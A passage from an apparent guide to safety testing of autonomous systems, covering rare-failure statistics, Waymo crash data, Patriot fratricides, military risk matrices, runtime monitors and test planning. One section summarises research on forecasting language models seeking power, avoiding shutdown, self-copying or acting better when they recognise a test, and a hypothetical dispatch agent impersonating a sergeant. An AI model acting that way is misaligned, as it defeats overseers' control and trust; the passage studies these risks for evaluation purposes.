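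Both methods estimate the breach rate of the simulated fleet. They reduce the error from having too few runs, but not the error from an inaccurate simulator or a wrong guess about how often people crouch. Testers should therefore report a simulated rate together with evidence that the simulator matches real vehicles.

### Counting what the testers already knew

The 3/n limit does not account for anything known before the test. The invented vehicle's maker might have proved that the software never commands movement while the detector reports a person, or an earlier model might have years of service without a breach. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express such knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible breach rates, and update it with the test results.

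The choice of prior can change the estimate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares a flat prior, which spreads the probability evenly over all rates, with Jeffreys' prior, which puts relatively more of it near zero. After 600 clean stops, the flat prior gives the invented fleet a 95% limit of about 250 breaches a year, while Jeffreys' prior gives about 160. Assessors use either one when they claim to know nothing in advance, so they can lower the limit by about a third without any new evidence about the vehicle. Statisticians also dispute whether Bayesian methods free testers from fixing the length of a test beforehand.

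Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior but may be able to defend a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no higher than this". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result for the claim being assessed.

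Suppose the base wants to be 95% sure that the invented fleet breaches the loading rule less than once a year. Write p for that rate, one in 50,000 stops. Before testing, the assessors have confidence θ that the fleet meets a stricter goal, ε, of one breach in ten years. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly one breach in ten years and everything else just above one breach a year, since a clean record has the most trouble telling those two cases apart. After n clean stops, the probability that the fleet meets the base's requirement is

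θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives the number of clean stops needed:

| Confidence in the stricter goal before testing | Clean stops needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 164,000 |
| 80% | 87,000 |
| 90% | 42,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessors are 90% confident before testing, they need little more than a quarter of the 150,000 stops that the ordinary calculation requires. If they are only 50% confident, they need more than 150,000, because the method is based on the most pessimistic interpretation of their doubts. If they are 95% confident, they need no test at all, so whoever accepts the residual risk should ask where the 95% came from.

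Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) introduced a variant of the method for driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They expect substantial advantages when a car's design justifies strong confidence in its safety before road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. Both conclusions depend on that confidence being justified, and an assessor has little basis for 90% confidence in planning software that was trained by reinforcement learning and has no service history.

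After one breach, the formula above no longer applies, and the simple version of the method leaves no confidence. The most pessimistic prior then puts θ at a breach rate of exactly zero, which the breach rules out. Assessors who expect a few breaches must therefore also commit to the lowest rate they consider achievable.

### How far driverless cars have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the 3/n rule. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. A hundred cars driving day and night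 at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million.

That distance is only enough to set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test a claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that the cars cause few enough deaths before releasing them.

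Koopman and Wagner did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was no higher.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but distance alone does not meet their test, which also requires that nobody has died. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

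It does report crashes with a serious injury or worse, at a rate 95% below that of human drivers. Its figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. A true average as high as nine could produce a count of three by chance, and nine would still be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93 for human drivers.

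Crowded districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate it uses for comparison toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because public data on how far people drive are annual averages. The figures leave out freeways and include almost no snow. They also combine many software versions, so they measure the cars' record over the years. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to judge each new release.

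An outside check gives broadly similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the company's own figure of 82%. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The check is not wholly independent, because IIHS took the driverless mileage from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

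Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims that compares its cars with recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than cars of all ages. This answers much of the objection, though Waymo took part in the study. Infobae also reports Koopman's complaint that aggregate safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

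His point matters to anyone with a list of prohibitions. If a driverless taxi moves off while a passenger has one foot on the kerb, and nobody gets hurt, the incident won't appear in any injury rate. The invented base would have to count such movements itself. Even a year of 50,000 stops without one would still be compatible with a rate of up to three breaches a year.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

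After release, a language model may answer billions of requests a day, while an evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands. Under the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean answers are compatible with three million bad ones in every billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by using information that a pass-or-fail count leaves out. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and most of their experiments used its Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

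The same prompt can produce different answers, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that passes once may still fail one time in 10,000. The researchers measure this probability for every prompt in the test and plot the ten highest values on a scale where theory predicts that the extremes will fall roughly on a straight line. They then fit a line to these values and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

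Here is how that might work for the invented base's dispatch agent. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of its test tasks lead to a breach at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least once in 1,000 attempts. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, each time the number of tasks grows tenfold:

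| Number of tasks | Exponent | Breach probability of the riskiest task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2% |

A test that ran each of the 1,000 tasks once would probably have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts per case, made forecasts from small samples of them, and checked the forecasts against the rest. The misuse tests used prompts meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 was to succeed, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close.

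The average error over all those forecasts was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold band must often have been wrong by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, the dangerous direction, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

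The researchers also tested whether the model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that a business might give it. Their forecasts of the share of instructions that would lead to a bad choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But the model only picked between two written options, and Jones and colleagues accept that it might act differently in open-ended situations.

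Even with an error of an order of magnitude, a developer may be able to tell whether to expect one incident a year or thousands. The forecasts assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model, or if the model behaved better because it recognised the test. The largest forecasts covered only several thousand times as many prompts as the sample, so the method's accuracy at a billion requests is unknown.

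Estimating these probabilities would also take more computation for agents. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular sentence directly from the model. A breach by the dispatch agent might take 30 steps, with many routes to the same result, so the testers would have to run each task thousands of times to measure a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers suggest importance sampling to reduce the computation, but leave it to later work.

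### When there is only judgement

Nobody has seen the invented dispatch agent send an email in a sergeant's name, and no simulator of the base's office exists, so the testers may have to ask people who know the agent how likely such an email is. In expert elicitation, analysts do this systematically by defining the event exactly, questioning each expert separately before any discussion, and asking for a range and the reasons behind it.

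People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In experiments that began in the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges. Feedback roughly halved that share, but it was still far above the intended 2%.

Experts have also disagreed widely about the risks of real machines. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

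Analysts can find out whose estimates deserve attention by including questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that gives more weight to the experts who do well on these questions. The weighted answers have usually been more accurate than a plain average. For the invented fleet, the analysts could ask the experts how many of next month's deliveries will be late. It is much less clear that skill at such questions carries over to events that happen once in a million stops, because hardly anyone has had the chance to learn from being wrong about those.

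The analysts can also ask for estimates of smaller parts of the problem. An engineer may have no idea how often the agent will impersonate someone, but a good idea of how often it faces a deadline it cannot meet. The base can check that part against its logs, so less of the overall estimate depends on judgement.

The estimate also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose three engineers put the chance that the agent will impersonate someone on a given working day at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, or roughly one incident a year. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 1 in 1,000, or about one incident in four years. Both are valid calculations, but either one alone would hide the fact that the engineers disagree by a factor of 100. The report should therefore give all three answers, with the reasons for each.

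It should also keep judgements visibly apart from measured rates. Using the invented results above, the testers might report:

| Behaviour | How often | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves during loading, dark and wet | 4% of stops (95% interval 1% to 10%) | 4 breaches in 100 stops |
| Vehicle moves during loading, other stops | At most 0.6% of stops (95% confidence) | No breaches in 500 stops |
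| Vehicle rolls after losing brake pressure | 1 in 100,000 stops | 3,000 simulated runs, not yet checked against a real brake |
| Dispatch agent impersonates someone | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per working day | Three engineers' opinions, no observations |

If the testers combined these rows into a single figure for the whole system, the engineers' guesses would look as well supported as the results from the 100 stops in the rain. For the last row, the testers should also write down what result would change the engineers' minds, such as one attempted impersonation in 500 simulated working days, and then simulate those days.

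## Estimating how bad the consequences would be

Suppose the hypothetical cargo fleet breaches the loading rule 250 times a year, about the highest rate consistent with 600 test stops without a breach. To estimate how many people that would hurt, the testers have to trace the steps from the vehicle starting to move to someone being injured.

The testers might find that in one breach out of five, some part of a person's body is in the vehicle's path, and that one in ten of those people fails to get clear. One breach in 50 then injures someone, so 250 breaches a year cause 5 injuries. The testers can check the two fractions separately, the first by filming loaders at work and the second with a dummy that measures force. Both fractions depend on the place. If half the people in the vehicle's path can't get clear because there is a wall behind them, the same 250 breaches cause 25 injuries.

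### Harm before anyone can intervene

The damage also depends on how soon somebody stops the system. Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings, the system's speed and the type of human control. A semi-autonomous system waits for approval after each task. A person can step in while a supervised system is running, but only after noticing the failure and working out what to do. Nobody can step in with a fully autonomous system until the task is over.

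Scharre compares weapons that attack radars, supposing that each mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that its operator has chosen, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. The Harpy munition can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for radars, but it destroys itself in its only attack. A hypothetical drone that needed no human approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps across thousands of miles. If a person had to approve each target, the drone might attack one wrong target before that person stopped further attacks.

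In the invented fleet, a vehicle reversing at 50 centimetres a second covers the metre between a soldier and a wall in two seconds. A dispatcher watching a screen probably can't stop the vehicle in time to prevent an injury, but a runtime monitor that stops it within a tenth of a second might. The dispatcher can prevent later injuries by halting the fleet, so testers should time the monitor and the dispatcher separately, starting the clock when the fault begins, not when the alarm sounds.

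People may notice trouble long before they understand it. Scharre recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, automatic safeguards and human operators reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open. The nuclear reaction had stopped by then, but the core still needed cooling. By contrast, halting a cargo vehicle at the invented base usually makes it safe, even before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

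Some harm can be undone, though often only for a limited time. If the invented base's dispatch agent wrongly deletes delivery records, staff can restore them from a backup. But if the base overwrites its backups every seven days, a monthly check will discover most of the deletions too late to restore the records. A crushed hand may never recover, no matter how quickly somebody stops the vehicle.

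### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, even though a person could intervene. Scharre's account draws on Army research and on a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Early in the invasion, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. An electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have exposed the mistake, but it failed. The battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed both of the Tornado's crew. A British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles had been too broad, and that the Tornado's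 own identification equipment had probably failed.

The task force called the weakness in identification "not exactly a surprise", because the same poor performance had shown up in many training exercises. It could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so "ready" authorised it to fire at once. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. When Scharre wrote, Army investigators still didn't know why the missile had struck that aircraft.

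Scharre argues that different people make different mistakes, which protects an army against mass failure. The Patriot record weakens this argument somewhat. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", and operators who share a manual, a display and a habit of trusting the system may well make the same mistake. A human approval step should count as a safeguard only if tests show that people reject wrong recommendations under realistic time pressure.

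Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft, a share of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. However, 60 batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which puts the failure rate at around one in a million per observation. Both rates are correct, but anyone who had seen only the lower one before the war could have dismissed the danger.

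### One fault in 20 vehicles

The invented fleet's 250 breaches a year average about one each working day, with an injury every ten weeks. If the breaches are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million.

Vehicles that run identical software can all fail at once. Suppose instead that the vehicles normally never breach the loading rule, but once every two years a faulty update makes all of them move at half their stops. With 200 stops a day, the fleet then breaches the rule 100 times a day. If the loaders report to different units and nobody combines their reports until five working days have passed, there will be 500 breaches and 10 injuries. Over two years, that again averages 250 breaches and 5 injuries a year.

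These failures would affect the base differently even though the average is the same. A faulty update would send ten people to the base's clinic in a week. If faulty updates arrive at random, there would be about a 60% chance of no breach in a year-long trial. A quick response would also matter more after a faulty update, since halting the fleet after one day would reduce the ten injuries to two. With independent faults, halting all 20 vehicles after a breach would prevent few injuries because the next breach would have a different cause.

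Scharre recommends that militaries consider the combined damage that all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. A base can limit that damage by installing each update on a few vehicles first. On two of the invented vehicles, the faulty update would cause about 10 breaches and an average of 0.2 injuries on the first day. An overhead camera would reveal the problem that day, but a base that counted only injuries might take a week to learn of it.

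A staged update catches only faults that appear during the trial period. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing the software on two of them near home would not have exposed the fault.

### The military's severity and probability tables

US military programs combine severity with probability using the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which Directive 3000.09 cites. The current version includes Change 1 of September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists that change's additions, which concern civilian harm and do not alter the risk tables. A working group had also begun to look for gaps in the standard, with a new edition in mind, but a supplement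 that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May still refers to 882E.

The standard has four severity categories:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million
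- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million
- **Negligible:** anything less

A risk matrix combines these categories with levels of probability. The words for the levels are mandatory unless the program gets approval to change them, while the numbers come from an optional appendix:

| Probability of the accident | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
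|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also a level called "Eliminated" for hazards that the designers have removed entirely. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

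The probability is that of the accident, so the invented fleet's testers would enter the 5 injuries, not the 250 breaches. They must also decide what to count them against. The standard allows flight hours, miles, years of service or the life of one item, among other measures, and requires programs to document their numerical definitions. Suppose that of the 5 injuries a year, 4 cost the victim a few days' work, 0.9 cause a permanent partial disability such as a lost finger, and 0.1 are fatal, which means one death in ten years:

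| Outcome | Number a year | Severity | Rating per stop | Rating per vehicle per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 4 | Marginal | Remote, so Medium | Frequent, so Serious |
| Lost finger | 0.9 | Critical | Remote, so Medium | Probable, so High |
| Death | 0.1 | Catastrophic | Remote, so Serious | Occasional, so High |

The same accidents get a lower rating in every row when the testers count by stop. The mandatory wording is a reason not to count that way here, because "Remote" means "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", and a vehicle that serves for ten years would injure two or three people. A reader who sees only the rating needs to know what the testers divided the number of accidents by.

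A team that enters only the worst outcome would classify the loading rule as Catastrophic, because breaking it could kill someone. That rating draws attention to the deaths but leaves out 49 of every 50 injuries.

### Ranking software by how much it controls

The matrix requires a probability, which the Department of Defense considers "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function. Software is usually specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability from past failures as they can for a brake. The standard therefore combines the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most critical. If the accident could kill, the invented fleet's software might rank like this:

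| Degree of control | Example from the invented fleet | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The planner drives off, and nothing can step in | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | The planner drives off, but an independent monitor has time to stop it | 1 |
| Redundant | The planner proposes driving off, the loader must press a button, and independent safeguards can block the command | 2 |
| Influential | A display shows the dispatcher which docks are crowded | 3 |
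| No safety impact | A program counts deliveries | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4, for lesser accidents, requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. If a program leaves out any of the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or to prepare a case for accepting the risk.

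Code analysis is less informative when software has learned its behaviour. A reviewer could read every line of the hypothetical planner and see that it multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, but not discover that those numbers make the vehicle creep forward. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on testing.

Adding a monitor doesn't improve the invented planner's index, since the autonomous and semi-autonomous rows both give 1, but it can lower the risk assessed later. The standard suggests counting the independent safeguards that remain once a software defect has taken effect. If the accident could be Catastrophic or Critical, the risk is High with no safeguards left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. Suppose a defect makes the planner drive the vehicle away during loading, and only the monitor can stop it. The risk is Serious, but it becomes High if a soldier tapes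 over the tailgate switch the monitor depends on. Two monitors that rely on the same switch would count as one safeguard.

### The dispute over risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a small risk above a much larger one. The problem is worst when severe accidents are rare and mild ones common, as in many workplaces. Cox showed that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

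The military matrix can misrank risks in this way. Here are two invented faults, each of which causes only financial loss:

| Loss | Probability in a year | Expected loss a year | Level | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 2 in a million | $24 | Catastrophic, Remote | Serious |
| $8 million | 8 in 10,000 | $6,400 | Critical, Remote | Medium |

The fault with the worse rating has an expected loss about 270 times smaller than the other's. Both faults fall into the Remote level because it covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so only the small difference in severity affects the rating.

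Defenders of risk matrices reply that their purpose is to screen a long list of hazards and send the worst to senior officials, not to rank every pair. They add that expected loss isn't the only reasonable measure, since an organisation may dread one large loss more than many small ones. The second argument is good when the Catastrophic outcome is a death, but it hardly justifies a factor of 270 between losses of $12 million and $8 million.

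Their best argument is that when data are missing and nobody knows the probability to within a factor of 100, multiplying it by a cost gives a figure that looks more precise than it is. The standard recommends using representative data and allows verbal levels when there are none. In 2015 the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm reviewed the criticisms and recommended better-designed matrices, along with diagrams that plot probability and consequence on continuous scales. The two invented faults would appear far apart on such a diagram.

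A program can also get approval to tailor the matrix. Splitting Remote into three levels, each covering a factor of ten, would separate the two faults, but someone would still have to assign new ratings to the cells.

Screening is useful only if someone acts on the rating. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), the military standard does little to define which mitigation strategies suit which level of risk. Cox likewise objected that managers can't tell from a rating where to spend money. Suppose the invented base can afford either a $50,000 bumper that prevents two injuries a year or a $200,000 sensor that prevents three. To choose between them, managers need those costs and injury counts, which a rating of Serious doesn't include.

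Testers can state the expected harm directly, such as 0.1 deaths and 4.9 other injuries a year, with a range and the evidence for it. But this would still not distinguish independent breaches from a faulty update. Analysts of nuclear and chemical plants plot curves of how often an event harms at least a given number of people. For the invented fleet, if a faulty update caused ten injuries on average, an event that injures ten or more would happen about once every four years, because nearly half of the faulty updates would injure fewer than ten. With independent faults, such an event would practically never happen. The base could use the matrix to decide which hazards need senior attention, and these figures to decide what to fix.

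### Escalation, legal breaches and lost trust

The military standard defines a mishap, its term for an accident, as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. Some of the worst consequences of a prohibited act don't fit this definition.

If a weapon fires at surrendering soldiers and misses, the shot may violate the law of war, but the matrix has no accident to rate because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The standard includes known fines and penalties in monetary loss, but only when they result from an accident. A fine is also a poor measure of how serious a legal breach is.

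Change 1 fills a small part of this gap. Its definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths, injuries and property damage during hostilities. Other effects on civilian life, including on essential services, count "to the extent practicable". But the severity categories stayed the same, so an attack that cut off a town's water might still rate as Marginal if the damaged pump was cheap and nobody was known to have fallen ill. Hales notes that the plan behind the change called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch and adjust its explosive power. Being able to abort shortens the time before somebody intervenes, and a smaller explosion reduces the harm if nobody does.

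Escalation is harder to rate because the damage depends on how an adversary responds. Scharre warns that sending a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol before a war could amount to letting it decide whether to start one. If the drone destroyed an unoccupied $2 million radar, the direct loss would be Critical, but the strike could also start a war. Rating every such weapon Catastrophic because war is possible would not distinguish a patrol over a quiet border from one during a crisis.

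In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a report of an attack, so the expected number of deaths from the false alarm can't be soundly estimated. Testers of a comparable system could instead describe the crisis in which a wrong action would matter most and ask commanders and diplomats how an adversary might interpret that action.

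Lost trust can also do more harm than the accident that caused it. By the military's criteria, the Cruise crash that led California to suspend the company's permits could rate as only Marginal, if the injured woman had no permanent disability and the financial loss was small. At the invented base, loaders might refuse to stand behind any of the 20 vehicles after the faulty update, even once the maker had repaired the software, and the base would then have to go back to trucks. Too much trust is also dangerous, as the Patriot operators showed. The base could track distrust by counting how often loaders wedge a pallet behind the wheels, and excessive trust by counting how often they turn their backs on a vehicle that hasn't finished parking.

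## Setting the scope of the tests and deciding whether to field

Testers rarely have enough time or vehicles to try every prohibited behaviour live, and for some behaviours a live trial would be the wrong method. For each entry on the list, they can run trials with a real vehicle, simulate the behaviour, analyse the design, or recommend a ban on use in the conditions that make it dangerous. The choice depends mainly on whether a trial could hurt somebody, how rare the behaviour is and whether the simulator includes its likely causes. The team for the invented fleet might decide as follows:

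| Prohibited behaviour | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle moves during loading | Live stops, first with a dummy | It could happen at any stop and could kill |
| Vehicle reverses towards a person at a wall | Simulation, then a few live runs with a dummy | No safe way exists to use a person |
| Vehicle rolls after losing brake pressure | Analysis and tests of the brake on a bench | Nobody has checked the simulated brake against a real one |
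| Vehicle blocks an ambulance | Simulation of the whole yard | It takes many vehicles and an unusual event |
| Vehicle slides during loading on ice | Ban on loading in icy yards | The yards freeze on only a few days a year |
| Dispatch agent writes in a sergeant's name | Simulated working days on a closed network | A live test would send false orders to real soldiers |

A ban on operating on ice needs its own test, because it works only if someone notices the ice. A dispatcher who relies on the morning forecast could send a vehicle to a shaded dock that froze overnight.

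### How US guidance sets the amount of testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the policy behind the testing manual, requires planners to use two assessments to justify the scope of operational tests. Neither assessment has a formula or a minimum number of trials.

The "risk-based level of testing" is an assessment of how much independent testing a program needs, given the decision ahead and the existing live data and simulation results. If the maker of the invented fleet had made 5,000 stops in its own yard, the military's testers might need fewer of their own. But they couldn't simply add the maker's stops to their total, because the instruction requires a formal process for deciding which earlier data are good enough, including a check on whether later changes to the hardware or software have affected them. The maker's employees can take part in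 operational tests only in the roles they will have in service, so one of its engineers can't clean the camera during a test unless that will be the engineer's job in service.

A mission-based risk assessment starts with what a unit must accomplish. The team identifies the functions the mission depends on and examines how enemy action, such as missiles, jamming or cyberattack, could affect them. If the invented base had to supply an ammunition depot by dawn, the team might concentrate on navigation and the radio link to the dispatcher.

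A planner who used only the mission-based assessment could neglect the loading rule, since a vehicle can injure a loader and still deliver its cargo on time. The Department of Defense also requires testers to assess safety hazards in hardware and software. Planners must therefore base the scope of the tests on both the hazard list and the mission.

### What a runtime monitor can replace

A runtime monitor can make up for some of the missing evidence about the main software. It is simpler to check, and its developers rarely need to change it, so its test results stay valid for longer. If the invented fleet breached the loading rule 250 times a year and a monitor stopped 99% of the breaches, 2.5 a year would remain. If one breach in 50 injured someone, injuries would fall from five a year to one in 20 years.

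To show that the monitor stops at least 99% of breaches, testers need about 300 demands without a miss, by the 3/n rule. A demand is an occasion when the vehicle starts to commit a breach and the monitor has to act. Testers can create demands by powering the wheels themselves while a dummy lies in the cargo bed, so they don't have to wait for the software to cause one.

A monitor reduces the testing needed to show that the fleet breaches the rule no more than 2.5 times a year, from 60,000 clean stops to 600 clean stops for the main software and 300 clean demands on the monitor. Confidence in this limit is somewhat lower, at least 90% rather than 95%, because it depends on two claims that each hold with 95% confidence.

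Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main system does. Suppose a tenth of the 250 breaches come from a leaking brake. Cutting power to the wheels can't stop a vehicle from rolling, so those 25 breaches remain, along with about two of the others. That makes about 27 a year, more than ten times the original estimate. Testers who start every demand by powering the wheels would never discover this, no matter how many demands they made. They should also make the brake leak, send a false "loading complete" message and cover any camera that the planner and the monitor share.

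Testers also need to count how often the monitor halts a vehicle unnecessarily. If this happened at one stop in 1,000, it would happen 50 times a year, and a few soldiers might respond by taping over the switch.

### Dividing 1,000 test stops

Five of the invented vehicles could make 1,000 test stops in 20 working days. One reasonable division is:

| Kind of stop | Number | Limit if nothing goes wrong (95% confidence) |
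|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, drawn at random from the base's delivery logs | 300 | Breaches at 1% of stops, or 500 a year |
| Difficult conditions inside the operating domain (100 dark and wet, 100 with a neighbour arriving) | 200 | Breaches at 3% of stops in each condition |
| Forced demands on the monitor | 300 | Misses at 1% of demands |
| Outside the operating domain (12 conditions, 10 stops each) | 120 | Breaches at 26% of stops in each condition |
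| Reserve for repeating surprises and checking repairs | 80 | Repaired fault recurs at 4% of stops |

Once the team has drawn 300 stops at random, it gains much more from using 300 of the remaining 700 to place demands on the monitor than from drawing all 700 at random. If the software and the monitor fail independently, a clean record on both sets of 300 gives a limit of five breaches a year for movements that the vehicle's software commands, and 400 stops are left for other purposes. A clean record on 1,000 random stops would lower the limit on the software's breaches only to 150 a year, from 500 with 300 random stops. A statistician might still prefer the larger random sample, since only random stops give a direct estimate of the overall breach rate.

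The random stops would include only about 15 in the dark and wet, so the team runs 100 separate stops in that condition. It runs another 100 in which a neighbouring vehicle arrives, because the vehicles make room for one another by backing up.

The 12% for conditions outside the operating domain is a judgement, since neither the instruction nor the manual sets a share. The 12 conditions might include ice, floodwater, smoke and an open day when children run around the yard. Ten stops have a 97% chance of exposing a failure that occurs at three stops in ten, but only a 10% chance of exposing one that occurs at one stop in 100. They are enough to find out whether the vehicle usually recognises that it has left its operating domain and stops somewhere safe. The share should be larger if nothing keeps the vehicles out of a flooded yard, and could be smaller if a locked gate did.

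The reserve is there because the instruction requires planners to allow time and resources for correcting deficiencies and verifying the corrections. Eighty clean stops are just enough to show that a repair has reduced a fault that occurred in 4% of dark, wet stops. However, the repair creates a new version of the software, and the other 920 stops tested the old one. The team must either repeat some of those stops or explain why the repair couldn't have affected their results.

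### Keeping people safe during the tests

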